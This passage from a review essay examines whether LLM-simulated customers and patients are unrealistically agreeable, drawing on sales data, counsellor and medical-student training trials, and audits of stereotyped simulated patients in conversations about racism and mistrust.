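The people in that study were also playing a part, since they were paid to pursue an assigned goal. Someone told to return a lamp can't lose interest in returning it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents seeking partners for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

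For the main test, Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at several points and had a language model write the parent's next message, given the parent's profile and the conversation so far. A second model then labelled the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages were resistant, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Messages weighing up the purchase made up 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. One real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked the price. On a scale from 0 to 4, the simulated messages overstated closeness to buying by 0.40 for non-buyers but only 0.09 for buyers. Chen concludes that simulated customers fail specifically to show declining willingness in the people whose willingness really declines. However, the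 match for buyers was less exact than the average suggests, because the share of their messages weighing up the purchase was also higher in the simulation, at 46.6% compared with 33.7%.

Chen then told the model that it could be uninterested, impatient or perfunctory. The error for non-buyers shrank to 0.10, but the simulated buyers became too reluctant by 0.19. In Chen's view, the model had learned how to act disengaged but not who should act that way.

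That conclusion is partly unfair, because the model had no way to determine which parents would buy. If ten parents had identical conversations up to some point, and then five said they were busy and left while the other five went on to buy, a perfect simulator would refuse half the time. It would look too willing to buy when compared with the five who left, and too reluctant when compared with the five who bought. The results after the extra instruction show much the same pattern, so some of the gap between buyers and non-buyers would remain even with a perfect simulator.

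Chen's other results are harder to dismiss, because they do not depend on sorting people by what they did later. Without the extra instruction, the simulated parents were on average closer to buying than real parents across both groups. They were too receptive mainly after a sales pitch, when they weighed up the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real parents. After a neutral question, the figures were 5% and 4%.

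### From customers to patients

A student who lectures Mr Hale about his tablets is much like an agent making a sales pitch. If chatbot patients have the fault Chen found, they will show interest when a real patient would be unmoved, and the lecture will seem more effective than it is.

Simulated parents might still teach the student something. Real parents resisted 10.6% of the time after a neutral question and 18.9% after the agent pushed them to buy. For simulated parents the figures were 2.4% and 10.7%, which are lower but show the same increase of 8.3 points. In this respect they resemble the generous but responsive patient in the worked example. The samples were small (85 messages after neutral questions and 169 after pushes), and the agent may have pushed and asked neutral questions at different stages of the conversation.

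Predicting who will leave should be less of a problem with a chatbot patient, because the teacher who writes the case can tell the model that Mr Hale has already decided not to come back. But AnnaAgent's high cooperation rate suggests that the model may not act on this.

Patients also differ from customers in ways that could make the error larger or smaller. A parent can stop answering a sales agent without consequence, whereas a patient in a consulting room has to say something and may need the clinician's help, so patients may hide their disengagement behind polite agreement. For such a patient, "let me think about it" would be a realistic reply, although Chen's scale would place it close to a purchase. The parents were also negotiating for their children in a culture where people often refuse indirectly. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to clinical settings, which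 need their own comparison with people.

The sales data are still a useful check on the cooperation rates, because a simulated client does not automatically become more realistic as it cooperates less. Real parents resisted in 16% of messages if they later paid and 25% if they did not, while ResistClient was uncooperative in 39% of its replies. However, the definitions differ, and people in counselling may well resist more than people shopping for a matchmaker.

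### Larger and newer models

So far there is little evidence that the problem fades as language models improve. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more like human customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Hoang and colleagues found that the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss played depressed patients more realistically than the 120-billion-parameter version in both designs. They suspect that stronger models end up sounding like therapists because they are too coherent and self-aware.

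Suh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained AI assistants on simulated users. Using a larger model to role-play the user brought no clear benefit. But when the simulated user had been trained on real people's messages, using a larger model raised the assistant's win rate over its untrained version from 68% to 75% on a set of real users' tasks. Size may therefore help once a model has suitable human examples to learn from.

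*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, published in November 2026, covers the newest models that have been compared directly with human simulated patients. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by replaying the clinician's side of 21 interviews about breathing problems. All ten models gave replies that were closer in meaning to the clinician's last line than the human players' replies were. This could reflect a tendency to go along with the clinician, or just a habit of repeating the question in the answer. Most of the models also gave longer replies than the human players, who averaged 13 words, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36. Longer replies leave more room for facts the clinician didn't ask for, but the study did not count those.

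The chatbots in that study also expressed more fear, disgust and sadness than the human players, and were neutral less often. Together with the early gloom of the simulated depressed patients, this suggests that a chatbot patient can sound more distressed than a person would and still be easier to help, so "too nice" is not quite the right description. But a patient describing a cough has little to resist, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 would yield to advice too soon. None of these studies tested the more capable models released since.

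Better instructions are the easiest remedy to try. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for GPT-5 mini to correct the differences they had found between simulated and human customers. Some features of its behaviour became more like people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

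## Studies of trainees who practised with chatbot patients

Only studies of trainees can show whether a chatbot patient that gives in too soon makes students worse at talking to real patients. Few of these studies measured how readily the chatbot gave in, so most of their evidence about over-compliance is indirect.

### What trainees say about chatbot patients

*Scaffolding Empathy* describes SimPatient, which researchers at Northeastern University in Boston built to train counsellors in motivational interviewing for people who drink too much. Each time the counsellor says something, the program updates four ratings of the patient: control over thoughts and cravings, confidence in resisting them, insight into the drinking, and the pull of alcohol. The counsellor can see afterwards how the ratings changed. Professional and student counsellors liked the system and felt more confident after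 using it, even though they wanted its patients to resist more.

So people can gain confidence from practising with a partner they find too easy. Some of that confidence may have been justified, because the basics of the method are worth practising with any partner.

A larger study in Berlin also had mixed results. In *Training Empathetic Communication Skills in Medical Students With a Role-Prompted GPT-4o Chatbot* (Müller et al., 2026), 162 medical students each had one typed conversation with a chatbot, which played one of four patients depending on how far the student had got in the degree. On a scale from 0 to 10, students' average rating of how well prepared they felt for that kind of conversation rose from 5.89 beforehand to 6.83 afterwards. Some students commented that the patient was unrealistically friendly.

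The 36 students who practised motivational interviewing had the smallest rise (0.50 points, not statistically significant). Müller and colleagues suggest that the method is hard to learn, and that a fundamentally supportive chatbot may be poor at showing the ambivalence and resistance the method is meant to address. This is plausible, but the data hardly support it, because students who practised breaking bad news gained 0.85 points, and with groups this small the 0.35-point difference could easily be chance.

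There was also no comparison group, and students gave their second rating just after reading feedback from the same model. The feedback included a mark, which averaged 83% with a standard deviation of only 5 points. Most students therefore got much the same mark, and a high one, which may have raised their confidence whatever they had learned. (Some still found it harsh.)

Pharmacy students at the University of Georgia also felt more confident after practising with chatbot patients, according to the university's own news service (Carl, 2026, *Using AI to build confidence in health communication*).

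Part of the appeal of a chatbot is that students don't feel judged. Redacción Médica's *Estudiante de Medicina* (2026) quotes a medical student who found it easier to talk to a pretend person for this reason. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training*, collected comments from students who had practised with either a chatbot or a person. Four of the 20 informative comments about human partners mentioned nervousness, but none of the 24 about the chatbot did. One of the four students who acted as patients also felt anxious watching the "doctors" struggle, and all four declined to play the role again.

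A practice partner who doesn't judge may well get a shy student talking, but a student who has practised only with such a partner hasn't practised noticing when real patients judge them, which they often do silently. *Estudiante de Medicina* describes future doctors looking for ways to learn without facing patients whose profile or history they find personally difficult. That is sensible as a first step, but those are the patients they most need to prepare for.

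Student satisfaction can't show whether chatbots are too agreeable, because students would probably be satisfied with either a chatbot that taught them well or one that flattered them. Students' preferences were also a poor guide in the German trials of actors and classmates.

### Practice with and without feedback

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* reports the most informative trial, which tested CARE, a system that Stanford researchers built to train novice counsellors. The researchers recruited 94 people in the United States and Britain who were interested in counselling but had less than a year's experience of it. The experiment took 75 minutes over Zoom.

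After a short tutorial, everyone chatted in writing with the same three patients in the same order. They spent ten minutes with a man who was lonely over the holidays, twenty with a veteran in court-ordered therapy, and ten with a young woman whose parents favoured her sibling. The first and last chats were the tests. During the middle chat, a randomly chosen group could read automatic feedback on each reply they sent. The feedback identified strengths and weaknesses, explained what to aim for and suggested a better wording. The other group talked with the veteran without feedback.

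GPT-4o played all three patients, so chatbots were the partners in the tests as well as in practice. Other programs did the scoring. They counted the share of each participant's replies that showed strong empathy, reflected well what the patient had said or asked a good question, and the share that contained an inappropriate suggestion. The table gives the change between the two tests in percentage points:

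| Replies containing | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 0.72 |
| Good reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 | 0.20 |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 0.22 |
| Inappropriate suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.02 |

Feedback made a clear difference only to empathy. Gains in reflections and questions were statistically significant in the group that got feedback but not in the group that only practised, and the researchers conclude that only the feedback group improved. But when they compared the groups directly, neither skill differed significantly, because the practice-alone group had improved a little too. A trial of this size could easily miss effects of about 0.2, so feedback may still have helped with both skills.

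The practice-alone group became more confident about listening and asking questions (d = 0.44) while showing less empathy. The researchers also ranked everyone on confidence and on performance. The practice-alone group's confidence ranked 11.6 percentile points below its performance on these skills before practice and 5.7 points above it afterwards. The feedback group showed no significant change, but the difference between the groups was not significant either.

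### Was the patient too agreeable, or was feedback missing?

These patients were not agreeable about advice, even though rising confidence and falling empathy are what one would fear from an overly agreeable patient. Experienced counsellors had helped write the patients' instructions, which told them to resist suggestions, to be reluctant to open up and to "respond to encouraging words with hesitation". The participant who complained of a patient stuck in a loop of polite refusals thought that most real people would call the third or fourth suggestion a really good idea just to end the conversation.

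The patients reacted to advice but not to empathy. Inappropriate suggestions fell by about the same amount in both groups, so participants may have learned from the patients' refusals without any feedback. But the patients responded no differently to an empathetic reply than to a cold one, so a participant who tried empathy saw no benefit. The researchers offer this as one explanation for the decline. If they are right, the trial supports the concern about contingent responses more than the concern about niceness, since the patients did refuse advice.

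Their other explanation is that the young woman in the last test was less emotionally forthcoming than the lonely man in the first, which led participants to ask for more information and express less empathy. Everyone met her last, and no group skipped the middle chat, so empathy might have fallen just as far without any practice. The change of patient might also partly explain the fall in suggestions. The difference between the two groups is more reliable, because both met the same patients in the same order.

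The missing feedback is therefore enough to explain why one group did worse than the other. Agreeableness can't explain the difference, since the patients were equally agreeable to both groups. The researchers think that a patient's reactions may be enough to discourage a bad strategy, but that trainees need explicit advice to adopt a better one. They may be right, but these patients didn't warm to empathy, so the trial doesn't show whether patients who did would have made the feedback unnecessary.

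This trial may also make feedback look somewhat better than it is. The researchers trained the feedback program and the scoring programs on the same collection of expert comments, so a participant who copied a suggested reply was copying roughly what the scoring programs were trained to reward. Participants who saw more suggested replies with strong empathy did later show more empathy themselves. The scoring programs were also imperfect, with scores between 0.56 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the human experts' labels.

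Only one case directly suggests that a yielding patient could do harm even alongside a tutor. A participant suggested that the patient speak with a religious leader, and the patient responded openly. The tutor's feedback recommended something else, but the participant stuck with the suggestion because the patient had seemed to like it. When the patient and the tutor disagree, a beginner may reasonably believe the patient.

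Without feedback, many participants continued to see giving solutions as their job. After the last chat, 48% of the practice-alone group said they had used suggestions successfully, compared with 14% of the feedback group. Some reported rephrasing the same solution several times to persuade the patient, much like the practitioners who argued with the resistant smoker. Feedback could also be discouraging. One participant, criticised on six of seven replies, concluded that "nothing's ever going to be right for this AI".

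Borg and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of AI-generated feedback in an eight-minute exam with a human standardized patient. Students who had received the feedback averaged 7.39 out of 10, and the comparison group averaged 6.68. The rheumatologist who marked the exam did not know which students had received feedback. The benefit evidently extends beyond tests with chatbots. But three of the five parts of the marking scheme concerned the medical history and clinical reasoning, and students had to diagnose a rheumatic disease rather than deal with a patient who had a reason to refuse help.

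### Chatbots against human partners

In the Nottingham trial, each student had one session with a chatbot and one with an actor, about a day apart and in random order. Tyrrell and colleagues asked the students to rate their own communication skills out of 10 before and after each session. The ratings rose by 1.14 points with the chatbot and 1.50 with the actor, a difference of 0.36 (margin of error 0.13 to 0.60).

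The ratings after the sessions, however, were almost identical, at 7.84 for the chatbot and 7.86 for the actor. Nearly all of the difference came from the ratings students gave themselves beforehand, which were 6.70 before the chatbot session and 6.35 before the actor session. Students may have rated themselves lower before the actor session because they were about to perform in front of classmates. If so, the actor's apparent advantage may come partly from nerves rather than from more learning.

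Students were more satisfied with the actor session (9.21 out of 10) than with the chatbot session (8.09), and the gap was widest for how well the session kept them engaged. Only 69% completed the six required chatbot conversations, and the average student spent just under two of the three timetabled hours on the chatbot session. Unlimited access to chatbots may therefore give students less extra practice than schools hope.

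The trainees were third-year students with about two weeks of clinical experience who were learning to take a history. Tyrrell and colleagues deliberately left out harder tasks, such as dealing with upset or angry patients. An over-compliant chatbot therefore had little opportunity to mislead the students, and their self-ratings would not have shown whether it did.

Sun and colleagues tested students' communication skills with human standardized patients before and after practice. They randomly assigned students about to start clinical placements at China Medical University to two hours of practice with either a chatbot or student actors, and analysed results for 82 students. Raters scored the tests using SEGUE, a checklist of 25 communication behaviours such as greeting the patient politely and avoiding leading questions.

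Both groups started at about 13 points. The chatbot group finished at 18.53 and the other group at 17.33, an effect size of 0.51. Most of the advantage came from the 17 "content" items, on which a student scores by doing something at least once. On the eight "process" items, which the student must do correctly throughout, the difference was small and not statistically significant (5.98 against 5.60). Handling a reluctant patient well presumably depends more on the skills measured by the process items.

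The chatbot group had two other advantages. Its students completed slightly more practice conversations, an average of 4.10 compared with 3.79. They also received a report after each conversation with scores, specific suggestions and sometimes model phrases, based on the checklist the raters would use. The other group got no feedback during practice and saw only its scores after each test. Sun and colleagues attribute the result to more practice and structured feedback rather than to anything special about a chatbot.

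They report in one passage that the chatbot group's lead remains significant after adjustment for starting scores and amount of practice (p = 0.01), but in another that it does not (p = 0.163). The first figure may come from adjusting for starting scores alone, which is the analysis their methods describe, and they base their discussion on the second. Adjusting for practice is also too narrow a test for a school's purposes, because if a chatbot's main benefit is that students get more turns, the adjustment leaves out part of that benefit. Neither analysis accounts for the difference in feedback, so the trial can't show that the chatbot was as good a partner as the actors.

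For *Medical Interview Performance Using an AI-Based Standardized Patient vs a Human Standardized Patient*, Yanagita and colleagues (2026) had 48 fifth-year students at Chiba University Hospital in Japan each take a history from a depressed patient and one with appendicitis. They did one interview by typing to GPT-4o and the other face to face with a physician playing the patient, in random order and at least three days apart. Two specialists scored the interviews, and their scores averaged 23.9 points for those with the physician and 22.7 for those with the chatbot.

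An easy patient should make an interviewer look better, as the actors may have done for the Swedish veterinarians, but the students in this trial did worse with the chatbot. They may have done worse because they had to type and could neither see a face nor use their own tone of voice, rather than because the chatbot was a hard patient. The trial also compared how students performed during the conversations, not what they learned from them.

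It does give another reason to distrust students' impressions. They were about equally satisfied with both patients and felt about the same rapport (5.4 out of 7 with the human and 5.3 with the chatbot). They also thought they had been more active in taking the history from the chatbot, although the specialists gave them lower marks for it.

The largest effect in these comparisons is on confidence alone. *AI-assisted virtual patient simulation and communication self-efficacy in healthcare professions students* (Merla, 2026) describes a pilot study with 56 students at the University of Foggia in Italy. As part of a 20-hour course, half practised with a chatbot that used ChatGPT's voice mode and half did traditional role-play with human facilitators. A week later, the chatbot group had much higher self-efficacy (d = 1.18), even after adjustment for earlier experience with AI.

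Nobody measured the students' skill, or their confidence before the course. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but with only 28 students in each, some of the difference in confidence could have existed already. The chatbot group was also no less apprehensive about communicating. An overly agreeable chatbot could produce this pattern of high confidence and unchanged fear, but so could a good chatbot whose students had not yet tested themselves on anyone difficult.

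### Examination scores

Several recent studies used an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students move between short stations and an examiner marks a set task at each. Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, followed 50 medical students in Britain over a year. They randomly assigned 22 to use a chatbot patient during the last three months, in addition to the usual teaching. The chatbot is also called SimPatient but unrelated to the Northeastern system. Its instructions described a patient who was "medically naïve and reluctant to volunteer information".

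The chatbot group's communication scores rose more than the other students', but the difference was not statistically significant. With groups of 22 and 28, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.8, so it could have missed a small or moderate benefit. The researchers had asked for at least ten 20-minute sessions, and only 17 of the 22 students provided complete data. The two exams also used different stations, and comparing scores with each station's pass mark only partly corrects for this.

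In an exploratory analysis, the students among those 17 whose chats contained more positive language, such as reassurance, tended to improve more. This result is hard to interpret because a chat may be positive either because the student handled a worried patient well or because the patient was easily reassured, however the student behaved.

Wang and colleagues cite two earlier studies whose results looked better. In a randomised trial of 56 students, those who trained with GPT-based simulated patients averaged 86.79 in a structured exam, compared with 73.64 after conventional role-play. In a non-randomised study of 145 students, the gap was much smaller, at 28.1 against 27.1.

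The largest trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, found a modest benefit. InterNICHE's *Studies Database* reproduces part of the abstract. The researchers randomly assigned 247 students early in their clinical training to two and a half months of either practice with a GPT-4 simulator or standard training. Faculty then scored them in an exam. The median score was 11.4 with the simulator and 10.7 without, according to OncoDaily's *Clinical Mondays*, which republishes a laboratory's summary. The simulator group also reported less stress.

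In *Effect of Large Language Model–Powered Virtual Standardized Patients on History-Taking* (2026), Yuchen He and colleagues let third-year students in China choose whether to practise with a chatbot outside class. Of 168 students, 120 did. The researchers then matched 40 of them with 40 similar students who had not. In an end-of-term exam with human standardized patients, the chatbot users averaged 87.71 and the others 83.74 (d = 0.52). The chatbot users did better on both communication and the content of the history.

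Matching can balance only what researchers have measured, and students who volunteer for extra practice may also be keener or study more. The amount they practised did not independently predict their scores, which is a little suspicious, though it may mean only that how well students practise matters more than how much.

Studies disagree about who benefits most. In He and colleagues' study, students who were already good gained about 6 points over the students they were matched with, and the rest gained about 3. The researchers suggest that students need a certain level of knowledge before practising alone helps them much. That would fit Norouzian's finding that the traditional workshop mainly helped therapists who already had some of the skill.

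At the University of New South Wales, the weakest students improved most. *Enhancing objective structured clinical examination performance through an artificial intelligence virtual patient* (Chan, Marjot and colleagues, 2026) reports on 43 final-year volunteers who practised emergency cases with a talking avatar and an automatic tutor. Their median exam score rose from 63 to 70, but the increase was not statistically significant. Eight other students, whom a senior physician had identified as needing extra support, had a statistically significant increase from 37 to 67.

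That result is less impressive than it looks, because people chosen for their low scores tend to do better next time even without help. Part of a very low score is usually bad luck. The study had no comparison group to show how much of the rise this explains, and the students had also seen the exam's format once before. In the survey, 83% agreed that the system had improved their confidence in taking a history, but only 61% thought it had helped their communication. Chan and colleagues report that delays, transcription errors and occasional confusion about roles made it hard to build rapport.

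Even a clear improvement in exam scores would be weak evidence about the effects of over-compliance. Most of these exams give marks for asking the right questions and reaching a sensible diagnosis, and a chatbot that answers everything willingly may be good enough for learning which questions to ask. Any harm would appear when a patient withholds an answer or rejects the plan, which few of the exams seem to have tested. Most of the studies also compared chatbot practice with no extra practice, so even a mediocre chatbot might have produced better scores.

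### From confidence to real patients

Results that look contradictory make more sense when sorted by outcome:

| Outcome | Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Müller and colleagues | Before and after one chat | Higher afterwards |
| Confidence | Tyrrell and colleagues | Chatbot or actor | Rose with both, slightly more with the actor |
| Confidence | Merla | Chatbot or role-play | Much higher with the chatbot |
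| Confidence | *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* | Feedback or none | No significant difference |
| Skill with a chatbot patient | *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* | Feedback or none | More empathy with feedback |
| Skill with a human simulated patient | Sun and colleagues | Chatbot with feedback, or actor without | Higher with the chatbot |
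| Skill with a human simulated patient | He and colleagues | Extra chatbot practice or none, by choice | Higher with the chatbot |
| Skill with a human simulated patient | Borg and colleagues | AI feedback or none | Higher with feedback |
| Communication score in an exam | Wang and colleagues | Extra chatbot practice or none | No significant difference |
| Overall exam score | Chan and colleagues | Before and after | No significant change in volunteers |
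| Work with real patients | None found | | |

The Chiba trial has no row, because it measured how students performed with each partner and not what practice did for them.

Students' confidence usually rises after practice with a chatbot patient, whatever the study design. In some studies students also became more skilled with a human simulated patient, but in each of these the students who did better had received automatic feedback, extra practice or both. These results are encouraging for complete training packages, but they don't show that the chatbot's own reactions taught the students anything, and the CARE trial gives some reason to doubt that they did. Most of the chatbots used versions of GPT-4o or other models that are now old, so newer ones may react better or worse.

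A review by Ismail and Zafira found little evidence that training transfers to real care. A 2026 review of dental education, *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, found no study that had followed learners from practice with AI to meetings with real patients.

Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned trainees to a yielding or a resistant chatbot, gave both groups the same feedback and then observed them with real patients. No existing trial is known to have varied how readily the chatbot gave way. Students who scored higher after practising with a chatbot may therefore have benefited even though it yielded too readily, and they might have learned more from one that yielded less.

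## Conversations about racism and historical mistrust

A simulated patient that forgives too readily could mislead students most when it plays someone with a lot to forgive. Some patients have had a doctor dismiss their pain or insult them because of their race, and others belong to groups that hospitals and medical researchers have abused. Either can lead to medical mistrust, the expectation that clinicians or health institutions may not act in the patient's interest. Schools want students to practise talking with such patients before meeting them on a ward, and a chatbot seems convenient for this.

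### The King's College London pilot

Radovanović and Li (2025), in *Co-Designing a Chatbot for Culturally Competent Clinical Communication*, describe a pilot with third-year medical students at King's College London. The aim was to teach cultural competence, which roughly means caring well for people whose background differs from one's own. Students typed to GPT-4o, which played one of four patients at an easy, medium or hard level:

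| Patient | Problem | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliza Li, 42 | A check-up puts her weight in the obese range | Surprised, and explains that plumpness means good health in her culture | Frustrated, and finds the advice out of touch with her culture |
| Alex Taylor, 28, a transgender man | Urinary tract infection | Shy but willing to talk | Very distressed, and may withdraw after a misstep |
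| Li Wei, 34, a chef's assistant | Stomach trouble, with little English and no interpreter | Polite, but needs simpler wording | Resists advice, and gets upset if misunderstood |
| Omar Ali, 50, a North African mechanic | Back pain, for which he prefers natural remedies | Doubts Western medicine but will listen | Defensive, and disengages if pressed about treatment |

The rest of the patient's instructions were short, telling GPT-4o to stay in the patient's role, use plain words and keep its answers brief. The case descriptions included a few cues about what would make a patient open up or withdraw, but didn't specify how much good work it should take to get a patient to open up.

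A typical conversation had seven messages from each side. When the student ended it, a second copy of GPT-4o graded the transcript from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including empathy and respect, awareness of one's own biases, historical context and systemic change. It also commented on each.

Students completed 29 conversations over two teaching sessions. They scored highest on empathy and understanding the other person, and lowest on historical context and systemic change. Scores did not differ significantly between the four patients. Students complained that the patients were too agreeable, and Radovanović and Li list this as one of the main limitations. A program that labels emotions in text detected more gratitude, optimism and nervousness in the patients' messages than in the students'.

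Radovanović and Li did not test whether students neglected history because agreeable patients never made them face it. They did not measure how readily the patients gave way, or say whether the complaints came from students who had chosen the easy version or the hard one.

The grading may explain the low scores just as well. The grader's instructions refer to the conversation as a debate. To do well on historical context, a student had to discuss past events that shaped the issue and link them to the present. To do well on systemic change, the student had to propose a remedy for the issue's causes in society. A good clinician would probably do neither in ten minutes with a man who needs treatment for an infection. Many students thought the feedback emphasized historical context too much, especially in brief or routine consultations.

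The high empathy scores are no more reliable. The grader was instructed to be supportive and to begin with what the student had done well, and Radovanović and Li leave comparison with teachers' marks to later work. The study also had no comparison group. The students could talk to each patient twice, so the 29 conversations may have come from fewer than 29 people.

None of the four cases was specifically about racism. No patient's description mentions racist treatment or an earlier bad experience with a hospital, so students had no such history to uncover. A student who raised colonialism with Mr Ali to please the grader would have been guessing from his origins that it mattered to him.

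The patients' nervousness faded as the conversations went on, and Radovanović and Li think the students were the most likely reason. That may be right, but the chatbots that Leins and colleagues studied also drifted out of character when nobody was trying to calm them. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need some conversations in which the student handled the patient badly.

### Where mistrust comes from

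The Tuskegee study is the best-known source of medical mistrust in the United States. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld effective treatment from them. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2018) compared older Black men with other groups before and after the press exposed the study. Among the older Black men, mistrust and death rates rose and visits to doctors fell. These changes were larger nearer Tuskegee.

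Other evidence suggests that knowledge of Tuskegee explains little of the mistrust people feel now. *The Legacy of Tuskegee and Trust in Medical Care* (Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist, 2005) reports a telephone survey of 277 Black and 101 white adults in Baltimore. Black respondents were more mistrustful but no more likely than white respondents to know about the Tuskegee study, and knowing about it did not predict mistrust. The two results are compatible, because news of an abuse can do great harm at the time without being the main reason for mistrust in another city thirty years later. Someone writing a mistrustful patient should therefore be wary of attributing all of the patient's mistrust to Tuskegee.

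Patients' own experiences of care also give them reasons for mistrust. *Addressing microaggressions in racially charged patient-provider interactions* (Kanter, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier research on white clinicians with strong implicit bias, meaning automatic associations that a person may not endorse or notice. With Black patients, these clinicians speak faster, dominate the conversation, show less warmth and finish sooner. Black patients rate these visits lower. Many also experience microaggressions, brief slights that may be intentional or not, and people who experience more of them report more distress and distrust. Elhilali and colleagues also cite research linking discrimination in medical settings to scepticism about health institutions and less use of care.

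Patients may show mistrust during a consultation by withdrawing rather than accusing the clinician. Kanter and colleagues describe a loop in which a white clinician becomes visibly anxious and a Black patient, remembering earlier slights and abuses such as Tuskegee, disengages. The clinician takes the withdrawal as a sign that the patient won't follow advice, which strengthens the stereotype that helped cause the anxiety. A disengaged patient may give short answers, accept the leaflet and leave, and so could look like an easy patient in a transcript.

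There is less evidence about what reduces mistrust. Kanter and colleagues cite research that found Black patients trust clinicians more when the clinicians show empathy, respect and concern, although a trusting patient may also bring out more warmth in a clinician. Kanter's team bases its own approach on a theory that people become close when one reveals something that makes them vulnerable and the other responds with understanding. According to the theory, trust grows as they repeat this exchange, so one good reply only begins to build it.

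But a single meeting can change what patients decide. For *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019) randomly assigned Black men in Oakland, California, to a Black or a non-Black male doctor. Before the meeting, both groups chose about the same number of preventive services. Afterwards, the men who had met a Black doctor were much more likely to accept each service, particularly the invasive ones. The experiment measured decisions, not trust, and training cannot change a student's race. Still, a mistrustful simulated patient who softens within one visit is not necessarily unrealistic.

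### What a patient who accepts one apology could teach

Suppose a chatbot plays Denise Grant, an invented 61-year-old Black woman who is hesitant to have a heart scan. Years ago, doctors at the same hospital ignored her sister's chest pain. The student says, "I'm so sorry. They should have listened to her." Mrs Grant replies, "Thank you for saying that. I feel I can trust you now. Let's book the scan."

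The student apologised well, but the apology should not have achieved what it did. Mrs Grant has not asked who will read the scan, or what she should do if her own pain comes back and nobody listens. She has no more reason to rely on the hospital than she had before the apology. A student who had this conversation repeatedly could come to believe that acknowledging a wrong settles it.

A real patient might answer the same apology with "They said sorry to her too." A student who expected gratitude may then apologise again, become defensive or decide that the patient is being unreasonable. If the student mistook the patient's wariness for a refusal to cooperate, practice with the chatbot would have added to the loop that Kanter and colleagues describe.

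This is an inference rather than a finding. It is based on the general argument about practice partners whose replies do not depend on what the trainee says. The closest observation comes from the Stanford trial, where one participant trusted the simulated patient's reaction over the automatic tutor's advice.

A generous Mrs Grant could also be useful, because some clinicians never get as far as an apology. Kanter and colleagues list avoiding the subject of race as one way bias shows. *Addressing racism in the workplace through simulation* reports that, after a Canadian workshop on anti-Indigenous racism, participants said they were reluctant to call anyone a racist or even to use the word "racism". Someone that hesitant might benefit from a patient who welcomes a clumsy first attempt. Some real patients would also accept the student's apology and book the scan.

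The chatbot would do more damage by giving the same thanks for every apology. "I'm sorry you feel that way" makes Mrs Grant's feelings the problem, while the student admits that the doctors were wrong.

### When mistrust becomes a stereotype

Telling the model that the patient is mistrustful could make it less agreeable, but this could be just as harmful. If the description also gives the patient's race, the model may present the mistrust as a result of race. Students would then meet a series of suspicious Black patients, perhaps all mentioning Tuskegee, and learn to expect suspicion from anyone who is Black. As clinicians, they would assume mistrust in real Black patients who don't feel it.

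Language models tend to make simulated people's opinions follow too closely from the groups they belong to. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) had several models answer survey questions as people with given characteristics and compared the answers with real ones. Political views account for about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but accounted for 60–69% among the simulated people. For confidence in banks, the share was about 1.5% among real people and as much as 67% in the simulation. The paper describes the simulated population as a caricature.

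These were survey answers about politics and society, and the most striking figures concern political views rather than race. They don't establish that a chatbot would exaggerate mistrust in a Black patient, but they are a reason not to assume that a model given a race and an attitude will treat the two independently.

An audit published on the preprint server medRxiv in September 2026 tested chatbot patients in conversations about pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a medicine that prevents HIV infection. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the preprint. The auditors varied six demographic characteristics in 216 combinations and asked fixed questions in 20 conversations for each combination, or 4,320 in total.

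Anal sex came up in the cases of all the gay men, 83% of the bisexual men and 3% of the heterosexual men. The six characteristics together explained 32% of the variation in an overall measure of sexual risk. Some difference between these groups is real, and the summary gives no figures for actual patients, so it is unclear how far the model exaggerated the difference. But not all gay men have anal sex and some heterosexual men do, so a student trained on these patients could easily learn to ask about identity instead of behaviour.

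*Assumptions about patients seeking PrEP* (Bunting, Feinstein and colleagues, 2022) treats clinicians' assumptions about patients who ask for PrEP as a barrier to care, alongside patients' own distrust.

The audit also assessed the written cases separately from the conversations in which the model played the patients. The model wrote women as heavier drinkers than men, then played them as lighter drinkers, and the two errors cancelled out in the finished conversation. A teacher who read only the finished conversations would have missed both. Yesil reports no separate result for race, and the audit covered only one medical topic. It is good evidence that chatbot patients can carry stereotypes, but it provides little evidence about how they would portray racial mistrust.

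Race affects which patients a model invents. HospiMedica's *Study Reveals Persistent Race and Gender Bias in Medical AI Models* describes research at Flinders University in Australia, where two models, both now old, wrote 36,000 short case descriptions for common conditions. Compared with real patterns of disease, the descriptions from both models still reproduced racial and gender stereotypes, even though the models were designed to reason before answering.

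In *Demographic biases in AI generated simulated patient cohorts*, two older OpenAI models each generated 250 British patients without being told who the patients should be. The patients differed from the census population in age, sex and ethnicity. Neither model produced anyone under 25 or over 56. A teacher who used these cohorts to practise talking about historical abuses would therefore have no patient with adult memories of the 1970s or earlier.

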